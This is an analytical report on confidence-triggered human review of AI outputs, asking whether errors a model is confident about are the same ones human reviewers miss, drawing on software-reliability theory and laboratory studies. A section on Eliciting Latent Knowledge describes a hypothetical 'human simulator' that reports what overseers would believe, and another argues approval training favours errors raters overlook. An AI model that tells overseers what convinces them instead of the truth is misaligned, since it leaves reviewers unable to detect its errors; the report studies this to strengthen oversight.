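# Whether a Model's Undetected Errors Coincide with the Errors Human Reviewers Also Miss

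## Confidence-triggered review and the two ways an error can escape it

Confidence-triggered review divides work between an AI model and human experts. The model produces an output, such as an answer, a bookkeeping entry or a change to a program, together with a number that should indicate how likely the output is to be right. If the number falls below a threshold, an expert checks the output. Otherwise the output goes into use unchecked. Organisations work this way because models now produce more than experts can read. The method relies on most of the mistakes being among the outputs with low numbers.

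Some errors come with high confidence scores, so nobody reviews them. More review of the same kind would fix the errors an expert would spot, but would do little about those an expert would also accept. Experts may often accept an error because it is subtle, persuasively worded, or deep inside a very long output. Developers also commonly train models to produce outputs that people, or a reward model imitating people, rate highly, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This training might favour errors that people fail to notice. However, people and models approach tasks differently and may well make different errors.

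### Why experts see only part of the output

The shortage of human review is clearest in software. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of code in a typical change at the company more than doubled in a year and the number of changes per developer rose 51%, mostly because of AI agents. Over the same period, the share of changes that a colleague reviewed within 24 hours fell. Review appears even scarcer in open-source projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 code changes that AI agents had proposed to popular repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and by the paper's counts a human took part in reviewing only about 16%.

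In other trades people still check everything, and the problem is the expense. Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, analysed 541,621 reviews in a working accounting system, where bookkeepers confirm or correct the category that a model gives each transaction. In 71% of cases the bookkeeper changed nothing. A company that pays for these reviews will want to skip the ones that change nothing, so it needs a way to predict which those are.

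### How the gate works

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) describes the basic procedure. The model writes an answer, and a scorer gives it a number between 0 and 1. Answers at or above a threshold take effect, and the rest join a queue for a person. To set the threshold, the operator needs a sample of past questions with reference answers, which everyone agrees to treat as true. The operator decides how accurate the accepted answers must be and looks for a threshold that achieves this on the sample.

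With a target of 95%, the best scorer that Alves and Vermeersch built accepted 62.1% of answers without review. Per 1,000 answers, that comes to about 621 accepted, some 31 of them wrong, and 379 sent to reviewers, some 163 of them wrong. So 43% of the queue was wrong, against 19% of all answers, and the reviewers' time went where the errors were. About one error in six never reached the queue. (The model was small and mostly answered reading-comprehension questions. The figures illustrate the mechanism and say little about current systems.)

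*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested the arrangement on fact-checking. The researchers had a model judge whether each of 1,918 AI-written sentences was accurate. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the majority verdict, and used the share of runs agreeing with that verdict as the confidence. They kept the model's verdict where the confidence was above 0.62 and used the majority verdict of human raters for the other 280 sentences. The combination was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the model alone.

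Working systems combine a confidence threshold with other checks. Adams and colleagues describe a system at Meta that accepts certain code changes without human review only if a reviewing model reports confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and classes every part of the change as safe. The reviewing model need not be the one that wrote the code, but below, "confidence signal" means a number taken from the model that produced the output.

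### Where the number comes from

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each. None of these is the probability that the finished answer is correct, so someone has to construct a confidence signal, and there are several ways to do so.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it, which gives its *stated confidence*. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for a multiple-choice answer and a number from 0 to 100, where 100 meant certainty and 25 a blind guess among four options. This method works with any model, including commercial ones whose interfaces often withhold token probabilities.

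*Token probability* estimates confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in its answer, typically by averaging their logarithms. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a variant in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability it assigned to "True".

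The DeepMind team used *sample agreement* as the signal. This method asks the model the same question K times and takes the share of answers that match the most common one, so if eight answers out of ten match, the signal is 0.8. A model that makes the same mistake every time scores 1.0.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also train a small classifier on them to predict whether an answer is right. Alves and Vermeersch's best scorer was such a classifier.

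Two measures describe how good a confidence signal is, and a signal can do well on one and badly on the other. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a signal is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers given a confidence of 0.8 are right. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

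Suppose a model is right 81% of the time and attaches 0.81 to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Now suppose a signal ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. Halving all its values would ruin its calibration, but the gate would work as well as before once the operator moved the threshold. Alves and Vermeersch found a mild version of this contrast. Their model's stated confidence was off by only 0.07 on average but had an AUROC of 0.57. The classifier on the model's internals was off by 0.22 but had an AUROC of 0.88, and a simple rescaling cut its calibration error to 0.006 without changing the ranking.

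Evidence on larger models comes from *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026), which tested three mid-sized models that reason at length before answering. Stated confidence from a single run gave an average AUROC of 0.71 in mathematics, 0.74 in the sciences and 0.69 in the humanities. Averaging stated confidence with sample agreement from two runs raised these to 0.84, 0.80 and 0.75. These signals are useful but still rank many wrong answers above right ones.

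### Sorting the errors

Each wrong output falls into one cell of a two-by-two table, depending on whether the confidence signal flagged it and whether a reviewer who saw it would catch the error.

| | Reviewer catches it | Reviewer accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** (signal below the threshold) | The error goes to review and the reviewer corrects it | The error goes to review and gets through anyway |
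| **Not flagged** (a confident error) | The error gets through, though a reviewer would have caught it | Shared miss: the error gets through, and a reviewer would not have helped |

The bottom row contains confident errors, which are wrong outputs whose signal is above the threshold. The right-hand column contains reviewer misses, which are wrong outputs that a reviewer accepts or would accept if shown them. The reviewers' false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs they judge correct. A shared miss is both a confident error and a reviewer miss.

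The bottom row of the table describes what a reviewer would have done with unflagged outputs. Reviewers see only flagged outputs, so running the system for another year does not show what they would have done with the rest.

Statisticians call a closely related problem the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, illustrates it with small loans. When a loan officer turns an applicant down, there is no repayment record, so nobody can tell whether the refusal was a mistake. D'Amour adds that human decisions, unlike a program's, cannot be rerun on old cases. An analyst can run new software on last year's applications, but cannot find out how an officer who decided with AI help would have decided the same case without it.

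In confidence-triggered review the gap is double, because the records do not even show which unflagged outputs are wrong. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, express this part as a formula. Take a group of outputs with similar confidence. Its accuracy is

θ = pμ + (1 − p)ν,

where p is the share that people have checked, μ the accuracy among those, and ν the unknown accuracy among the rest. If people check nothing above the threshold, p is zero for that group and θ equals ν, which could be anything from 0 to 1 as far as the review records go. The sample used to set the threshold gives an estimate, for as long as the incoming work resembles it. And even a perfect estimate of ν would only count the confident errors. It would not say how many of them a reviewer would recognise.

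Much work on where to set the threshold excludes the right-hand column by assumption. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) treats human reviewers as always correct, a simplification the paper states openly and defends as a way to isolate the effect of the threshold. The cost calculation in *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, counts a wrong prediction as caught once the system sends it to a person.

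Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, puts the reviewer's mistakes back in. Let q be the probability that an output is correct, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a review, and r the probability that an error remains after review. Accepting the output unseen costs (1 − q)L on average. Reviewing it costs c + rL. Review is therefore worth paying for only when

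q < 1 − r − c/L.

If a review costs a twentieth of what an error costs and reviewers are perfect, every output below 95% confidence should go to a person. If one reviewed output in ten is still wrong (r = 0.1), the cut-off drops to 85%. But Lonkar's rule uses the same r for every output, and the question is whether one value is enough. If reviewers do worse on high-confidence errors, r is largest where confidence is highest.

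### One set of totals, two amounts of overlap

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and 100 of them are wrong. The confidence signal flags 60 of the errors and misses 40. If reviewers saw all 100 errors, they would catch 70 and accept 30.

If the two kinds of miss are independent, reviewers catch 70% of both flagged and unflagged errors, which is 42 of the 60 flagged and 28 of the 40 unflagged. That leaves 12 shared misses (30% of the 40 unflagged errors). But the misses might coincide more often than chance would produce, because whatever makes the model confident in an error also makes the error look right to people. Then reviewers might catch 54 of the flagged errors and only 16 of the unflagged ones, leaving 24 shared misses.

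| | Independent: caught | Independent: missed | Coinciding: caught | Coinciding: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (60) | 42 | 18 | 54 | 6 |
| Not flagged (40) | 28 | **12** | 16 | **24** |
| All errors (100) | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 |

In both versions, the signal misses 40% of the errors and reviewers have a false acceptance rate of 30%. But in the second version, that 30% is an average of 10% on flagged errors and 60% on confident ones, which changes what an audit of unflagged outputs would find. Based on the totals alone, the share of errors missed by both the signal and the reviewers could be anywhere from 0% to 30%.

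Most studies measure only one margin of the table. Tests of confidence signals give the row totals. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), for instance, reports that if a reviewer had time for a fifth of all answers to financial questions, signals taken from the model's outputs would send them 7–25% of the confident wrong ones. It counts an error as "caught" once it is sent to a person. Tests of human reviewers give the column totals, usually for a set of errors that the experimenters chose without regard to any model's confidence. Multiplying a rate of 40% from one study by a rate of 30% from another to get 12% assumes that the two are independent, which is the question at issue.

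Some figures that resemble the overlap count only errors that people caught. Sinha and Pandey calculated that if bookkeepers had reviewed only the 20% of transactions with the lowest model confidence, they would not have made 36.3% of the real corrections. Bookkeepers did correct every error behind that percentage, so it belongs in the left-hand column. The data don't include the shared misses, which nobody corrected. Shared misses can also go uncounted when outputs are scored against reference answers, which people often write. If those people overlooked the same error, the output counts as correct and the error never enters the table.

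### Three claims that need different evidence

People who worry about shared misses may be asserting any of three things.

One is the weak claim that shared misses exist, which a single well-documented case is enough to prove. Even if misses were fully independent, there would be 12 shared misses in the example.

The model and the reviewers may miss the same errors more often than chance would predict, with 24 shared misses where independence predicts 12. Only a study that records both the model's confidence and the reviewers' verdicts on the same errors can test this directly, and the answer may differ between pairings of model and reviewers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI systems that write and test software, treats independence between a human and a machine as something to measure for each pair, and warns that a badly organised review process easily destroys it.

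The last claim is that shared misses are the most harmful errors, which counting errors cannot establish. All 24 shared misses might be trivial, while one of the 6 flagged errors that slipped past a reviewer could be a wrong drug dose. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes the related point that the order of review should depend on an error's impact, whether a reviewer could do anything about it, and the resources needed to check it, as well as on how likely the output is to be wrong. The claim is persuasive because nobody ever finds a shared miss, but under confidence-triggered review nobody checks the other confident errors either. In the independent version of the example, those 28 errors do damage along with the 12 shared misses. The shared misses differ in that the same reviewers would not have caught them even if asked to check.

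## Theoretical reasons for shared and separate misses

Software engineers have long argued over whether two checkers miss the same errors. The argument began with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter compares the outputs. If each of two versions fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, both fail on only one in a million. Engineers used paired programs in the Airbus A310's wing-flap controls and in Swedish railway signalling. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and reports that people are experimenting with it again, now that language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

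A confidence signal and a human reviewer are also a pair of checkers, so the same theory applies to them.

### Errors that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that the multiplication can fail even if the teams never speak to each other. Give each input a difficulty t, which is the share of all the programs people might write for the job that would fail on it. Now pick two programs at random. On any one input they fail independently, so the chance that both fail is t². Averaging over inputs gives

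P(both fail) = E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t),

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. The first term on the right is what multiplication gives. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all the inputs that occur in practice are equally hard. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than independence predicts, because one failure is evidence that the input was a hard one.

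Two programs can fail together far more often than by chance. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs. One occurs 99% of the time and makes no program fail. The other four are rare and make between 10% and 70% of programs fail. A random program therefore fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0034% of inputs, but the true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times higher. When one program fails, the other also fails 64% of the time.

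This applies to review with "wrong outputs" in place of "inputs" and "missing the error" in place of "failing". If some errors are hard to detect by any means, the model's confidence signal and the reviewers will tend to miss the same ones.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the researchers accepted it only after it passed 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every program on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already passed several million.

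Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together, so a common teacher does not explain the shared failures.

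About half the faults involved more than one program, and the shared ones were generally more obscure than the rest. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts.

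Knight and Leveson warned that the result came from one application and might not extend to others. Extra versions were still useful. Littlewood and colleagues report that three-program voting systems assembled from the 27 programs were, on average, ten times as reliable as single programs, though the gain would have been larger if the programs had failed independently.

### When the checkers find different things hard

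Eckhardt and Lee's model gives both checkers the same difficulty for each item. That suits two programmers with similar training better than it suits an accountant and a token probability. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two differ. If an item has difficulty a for one checker and b for the other, then

P(both fail) = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b).

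The covariance is positive if the same items tend to be hard for both, zero if the difficulties are unrelated, and negative if items that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

In the example of 100 errors, where the signal misses 40 and reviewers would miss 30, any of these outcomes is possible. Suppose the errors are split into two halves, A and B, and the signal misses 80% of half A and none of half B. Suppose also that the signal and the reviewers miss errors independently within each half.

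| Reviewers miss | Flagged, caught | Flagged, accepted | Unflagged, would be caught | Shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of A, none of B | 54 | 6 | 16 | 24 |
| 30% of each | 42 | 18 | 28 | 12 |
| None of A, 60% of B | 30 | 30 | 40 | 0 |

The top row is the coinciding version of the example, and the middle row is the independent version. Difficulty still varies greatly for the signal in the middle row, but this produces no excess overlap because the reviewers find both halves equally hard.

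Negative covariance is possible, but an operator can't count on it. In their review, Littlewood and colleagues mention that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from the 27 programs and a negative one in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which they call "rather a contrived" case. Littlewood and colleagues also doubt that engineers can assume independence when two safety systems use different sensors and physical principles, since the people who design them may still make mistakes on the same parts of the problem. A person and a language model differ more than two such systems do, but how much their difficulties differ has to be measured. Studies that gave both the same items are discussed later.

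### Why the misses might coincide

One reason to expect positive covariance is that language models learn from text that people wrote. If most writing on a subject repeats a false belief, the trained model gives the false statement a high token probability and repeats it across samples, so sample agreement is high too. A reviewer who holds the same belief has no reason to object. Knight and Leveson similarly considered, among other explanations, that shared faults may reflect "typical human misconceptions" which ordinary checking does not easily detect.

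The argument is strongest for lay reviewers. An organisation hires experts partly because they don't hold the popular misconceptions about their field. A neurologist, for example, will not let through the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains. The errors an expert shares with the model are more likely to be those of the profession, such as relying on a superseded guideline that textbooks still print.

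Another reason is selection. Training on human approval penalises the errors that raters notice and leaves alone, or even rewards, the ones they overlook. Let H stand for "raters would overlook this error" and S for "this error survives training". Bayes' rule gives the share of surviving errors that raters would overlook:

P(H | S) = P(S | H)P(H) / [P(S | H)P(H) + P(S | not H)P(not H)].

Suppose a model makes 100 errors before training, and raters would overlook 30 of them. If training removes four-fifths of the 70 errors that raters notice and none of the others, 44 errors remain. Raters would overlook 30 of those 44, so the share they overlook rises from 30% to 68%.

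The false acceptance rate has more than doubled, although the raters are as careful as before and overlook the same number of errors. Selection of this kind makes the model better and its remaining errors harder to spot. So a rise in the false acceptance rate after training does not show that the model has become more deceptive. Training might also create new errors that people overlook, which would be worse. The experiments on approval training are relevant to this possibility.

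When people filter out the errors they can see, the errors they miss remain. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests tend to catch faults unique to one program, while faults common to several programs survive. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* uses a mathematical model to examine how debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse.

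Selection leaves errors that reviewers miss, the right-hand column of the table, but a further step is needed to show that the model misses them too. Reinforcement learning makes approved outputs more probable, so an error that raters repeatedly approve should gain token probability and appear in more of the repeated samples. With both signals higher, training would move overlooked errors above the threshold while suppressing the ones raters notice. This step is plausible, but it doesn't follow from Bayes' rule and needs its own evidence. The raters in training are also often not the experts who later review the model's work, so a specialist may catch some of the errors the raters overlooked.

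The most extreme argument for coincidence comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. The report describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. To forecast well, the predictor must represent what is happening in the vault, including things the camera doesn't show. A second part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

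The developers train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence. Two quite different reporters would do well on these cases. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal picture of the vault into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person who saw the same video and actions would believe, and gives that as its answer. The two agree on the training cases, so training can't distinguish them. If the labellers make a mistake, the simulator fits the data better because it copies the mistake. When a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a false image, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

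Overlap would be close to the worst case if an operator relied on a human simulator's stated confidence. When asked how sure it is, a human simulator gives the confidence a human observer would have, which is high where people would be convinced and low where they would have doubts. If this signal and the reviewers each missed 30 errors in 100, they would miss the same 30, whereas independent misses would have only 9 in common on average.

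Christiano and colleagues use the simulator as a counterexample to one training method because they want methods that work even in the worst case. They do not predict that training would produce it, and they remark that it is not obvious which reporter training would find. Ruling the simulator out has proved difficult. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a simulator that uses this state as a random seed to pick one of the stories a person might believe, so its answers vary but are no more honest.

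The argument applies most directly to a model's stated confidence, which is itself an answer to a question. It also applies to a classifier trained on the model's internals if people supplied the labels, because "true" and "convincing to the labellers" may fit those labels equally well. The argument is weaker for agreement between samples, which doesn't require training on human labels.

### Why the misses might separate

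Language models also make mistakes that no competent person would make. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that human errors cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge, where people often admit that they don't know. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong, for example, will probably get others wrong. Language models, they argue, err at seemingly random points across all subjects. A model may be as likely to get a calculus problem wrong as to state that cabbages eat goats, and it sounds equally confident throughout.

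An error like the cabbage one belongs in the bottom left of the table, because the signal does not flag it but any reader would catch it. If most confident errors were like that, reviewing a sample of the accepted outputs would be very productive.

But Schneier and Sanders also list similarities. Like people, models answer differently when a question is reworded, favour familiar names, and lose track of the middle of long documents. Schneier and Sanders also propose using human feedback to make models' mistakes more human-like, by penalising unintelligible mistakes more heavily. By the selection argument, ordinary approval training already does some of this. Raters notice absurd errors most easily, so those errors should disappear first, and the case for separate misses weakens as models improve.

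Misses can also separate in the other direction, when the model's outputs contain signs of uncertainty that a reader can't see. Suppose an invented citation has a plausible author, a real journal and a sensible year. A reader who sees it once has no reason to suspect it. If the operator asks the same question ten times and gets seven different citations, sample agreement is low and the system flags the answer. The vault example is similar, because the predictor's internal state includes the theft even though the video looks normal.

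Confidence-triggered review may achieve nothing here, even though the model flags errors that people miss. The system sends the citation to a reviewer, who finds it plausible and approves it. In the bottom row of the Littlewood and Miller table, there are no shared misses, yet triggered review catches only 30 of the 100 errors, the fewest of the three cases. Hidden doubt is useful only if the flag changes what the reviewer does, for instance by prompting a search for the cited article. The reviewer's false acceptance rate on flagged outputs then falls, and so does the 30% that the example treats as fixed.

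### What overlap does to a review system

Suppose the signal in the example flags 300 of the 1,000 outputs, so the other 700 go into use with 40 errors among them. Suppose also that reviewers correct every error they catch.

| | Independent misses | Coinciding misses |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that triggered review catches | 42 | 54 |
| Errors still in use afterwards | 58 | 46 |
| Errors a full audit of the 700 would add | 28 | 16 |
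| Errors left in the 700 after that audit | 12 | 24 |
| Errors left anywhere after that audit | 30 | 30 |

Triggered review catches more errors when the model's and reviewers' misses coincide than when they are independent. Reviewers can catch 70 errors in either case, but 54 of those are in the review queue when the misses coincide, compared with 42 when they are independent. The same 300 reviews therefore leave fewer errors in use, so coincidence is better for an operator with no time to check anything else. This arithmetic only partly supports the claim that human review fails exactly where it matters when the misses coincide.

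Coincidence makes the audit of the accepted outputs less effective. Under independence, reviewers who read all 700 would find 28 of the 40 errors, about one for every 25 outputs. Under coincidence they would find 16, about one in 44, and would put the error rate at 2.3% when the true rate is 5.7%. An auditor who knows that reviewers accept 30% of errors overall, and corrects for it, would estimate 16 / 0.7, or about 23 errors, instead of 40. So the claim holds if human review is meant to vouch for what the system accepted, but fails if it is meant to remove as many errors as possible in limited time.

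This comparison keeps both totals fixed, but they may not stay fixed in practice. Suppose reviewers still catch 70% of flagged errors, but confident errors become more convincing and reviewers would now catch only 16 of those 40. Triggered review still catches 42 errors, as in the independent version, but reviewers could catch only 58 in all instead of 70, so the added overlap has no compensating benefit. Whether a rise in overlap helps triggered review therefore depends on whether reviewers have become better at catching flagged errors or worse at catching confident ones, and a single figure for overlap does not distinguish the two.

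Overlap also spoils a standard way of estimating how many errors nobody has found. Ecologists count animals by capture and recapture. They catch and mark n₁ animals, release them, and later catch n₂, of which m already carry a mark. If all animals are equally easy to catch, the population is about

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) applied the method to reviewers looking for defects, where a defect that two reviewers both find counts as a recapture. In the example, suppose the signal finds 60 errors and the reviewers find 70. (Counting the signal's 60 requires a more reliable check of which flagged outputs are wrong.) Under independence, 42 errors are common to both, and the estimate is 60 × 70 / 42 = 100, which is the true total. Under coincidence, 54 are common to both, and the estimate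 drops to about 78. The two checkers have found 76 different errors between them, so the operator concludes that about 2 remain, when 24 actually do.

Capture-recapture estimates can be too low because, as Eckhardt and Lee identified, some errors are easier to find than others. Two checkers agree on the easy ones, and their agreement makes it look as if few errors remain. Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on requirements documents that software professionals at NASA had inspected. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* likewise found that underestimation may be substantial when there are too few inspectors. A model's confidence signal and one human reviewer count as only two inspectors, fewer than the four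 that Briand and colleagues found necessary.

An alternative is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewers find. Briand and colleagues cite an earlier objection that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. If so, this method overestimates the share of errors that reviewers find and again underestimates how many remain.

### When handing a case to a person helps

A low confidence score is a reason for human review only if the reviewer will do better than the model. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) illustrates this with a melanoma-screening model that is unreliable on a rare form without pigment. A confidence threshold would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising that form, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain verdict. The paper also proves that a rule that ignores the human's strengths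 and weaknesses is equivalent to one that considers them if the human's expected loss is the same on every case. Lonkar's cost rule makes this assumption by using a single error rate r for all reviewed outputs.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the best possible rule when all mistakes cost the same. For a case x with true answer Y, let M be the expert's answer. The system should hand the case over when

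max P(Y = y | x) ≤ P(M = Y | x),

where the maximum is over the possible answers y. The left side is the chance that the best available machine answer is right, and the right side is the chance that the expert is. A fixed confidence threshold looks only at the left side.

Mozannar and Sontag's expert decides from scratch, whereas a reviewer starts from the model's output and may spoil a correct one, so the comparison here is between accuracy before and after review. Suppose reviewers wrongly change 3% of the correct outputs they see. Among the 300 flagged outputs, 240 are correct and reviewers spoil about 7, far fewer than the 42 or 54 they repair. Among the 700 accepted outputs, 660 are correct and reviewers spoil about 20. If the misses are independent, reviewers also repair 28, so auditing all 700 gives a net gain of 8 correct outputs. If the misses coincide, reviewers repair 16, and the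 audit leaves the outputs slightly worse. The reviewers' overall accuracy is the same in both cases, so only the overlap determines whether reviewing the accepted outputs is worthwhile.

Mozannar and Sontag show that the obvious way to apply the rule, estimating both sides separately and comparing them, can go wrong. In their example, the expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, and the model can only draw a single straight line between classes. If developers train the model on its own, the line is fitted to both groups at once and fits neither. Training it together with the rule for handing cases over can send the larger group to the expert, so that the line only has to fit the smaller group, where the expert is weaker.

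Such training uses samples that contain the case, the true answer and the expert's answer. Learning where experts outperform the model requires samples in which the model is confident, but review triggered by low confidence supplies none.

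## Laboratory tests of errors that confidence signals miss

Researchers can fill part of this gap in the laboratory by asking a model questions for which they have reference answers. They can then check every output, including those a deployed system would have accepted without review, to see how many errors came with high confidence and what those errors are like. Most of these tests involve no human reviewers.

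### Errors that come back in every sample

Sample agreement can miss errors because a model may give the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, named these self-consistent errors and counted them. They took the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable next token. If that answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more with some randomness and used a language-inference model to judge whether each meant the same as the first. They classed the error as self-consistent if all 15 matched and as "inconsistent" otherwise.

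The definition is strict. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability p each time, all 15 samples match with probability p¹⁵, which is 46% for p = 0.95 but under 4% for p = 0.8. It therefore mostly picks out errors from which the model hardly ever departs. (The count also depends on the amount of randomness. Tan and colleagues used a fairly low setting, at which answers repeat more.)

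The test covered five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four of Meta's Llama models, from 1 to 70 billion, using two sets of short factual questions. Inconsistent errors fell steeply as models grew. Self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

Tan and colleagues do not establish why, but they suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training as possible causes. The number of self-consistent errors can stay level even if the errors themselves change. A larger model guesses less, so it correctly answers some questions on which a smaller model wavered between wrong answers, but it may settle on one wrong answer to others. The number stays level if about as many errors become self-consistent in this way as stop being self-consistent.

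The researchers then tested four kinds of detector on each type of error separately, using four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Semantic entropy, which is similar to sample agreement, groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. The researchers trained the probe, a classifier on the model's activations, on one question set and tested it on the other. The ranges cover all four models and both question sets.

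| Detector | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probability the model assigns to "True" | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy (10 samples) | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's own activations | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Same probe plus a second model's activations | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

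Semantic entropy's collapse follows almost by definition, because the researchers selected errors whose samples agree. Some correct answers vary between samples, so the errors can look more certain than the correct answers, which pushes the AUROC below 0.5. The other rows are more informative because the errors were not selected by token probability or activations. Those signals also got worse, which suggests that errors missed by one confidence signal tend to be missed by the others. Of the signals taken from the model alone, the probe still did best on self-consistent errors in seven of the eight comparisons.

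The last row uses a second language model, which reads the first model's answer. A separate probe on the second model's activations produces another error score, and the final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores. In one test on science questions, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's own probe reached 0.83, and adding a 70-billion-parameter Llama raised this to 0.88. When the second model was the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, the best weighting gave no weight to the first model's activations. The improvement is therefore better described as a second opinion than as a better confidence signal. It works because different models seldom share self-consistent errors, which is covered in the later section on second models.

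### Wrong answers from models that know the right one

A model can be certain and wrong because it has learned something false. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) excluded those cases and looked for errors that a model makes with certainty even though it demonstrably has the right answer.

The researchers first asked the model each factual question plainly, six times, and kept the question only if the model gave the reference answer every time. Then they asked it again with added context. In one version, the prompt opened with a child asking for help with a big school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob were revising for a hard test, and the text contained a few spelling mistakes. The model now answered some of the questions incorrectly.

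To decide which of these errors were made with high certainty, Simhi and colleagues measured the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the certainty threshold that minimized the total number of wrong answers above it and right answers below it. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the threshold, depending on the model, prompt and measure. A model with 27 billion parameters did no better than one with 9 billion. Instruction-tuned versions did worse, which is consistent with the loss of calibration examined in the experiments on approval training.

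Noise alone could push some errors above any certainty threshold, so the researchers checked whether the same questions produced high-certainty errors under both the child's prompt and the students' prompt. When certainty was measured by token probability, 18% to 36% of the questions that produced such errors under either prompt did so under both, depending on the model and question set. For random groups of errors of the same size, the overlap was 3% to 13%. Some questions are therefore more prone to high-certainty errors, though most of those errors appeared under only one of the prompts.

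An operator could easily expose these errors by wording each question in two different ways and comparing the answers. The answers should disagree, because the model gets every question right when asked plainly. Asking ten times in the same words could miss the errors. A reviewer can also look up the facts, and the experiment gives no evidence that people would find the wrong answers especially convincing.

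### An audit of Apple's on-device model

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) addresses more directly what a reader could notice. It audits a widely used product, Apple's on-device language model, which has roughly 3 billion parameters and is available to app developers. An app can show the model's answers to users without a reviewer checking them first.

The model's stated confidence was useless for filtering out errors. On factual questions it averaged 98.8 out of 100 and had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. About 68% of the answers were both wrong and given with a stated confidence of at least 80. The model also confidently made up answers to 69% of 110 questions that rest on a false premise, such as asking for a property of something that doesn't exist. Three other small models did so on 7% to 26% of them.

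Pandey and colleagues then tested whether the features of an answer that are visible to users reveal that it is wrong. They took 3,019 short answers with high stated confidence, 858 right and 2,161 wrong, and measured 15 such features, including length, readability, hedging words, specific details and stated confidence. A classifier trained on all 15 separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.55, and a more flexible classifier reached 0.57. The paper describes this model's errors as harder to spot than those of the other three models, though its figure for Google's Gemma, 0.54, is slightly lower.

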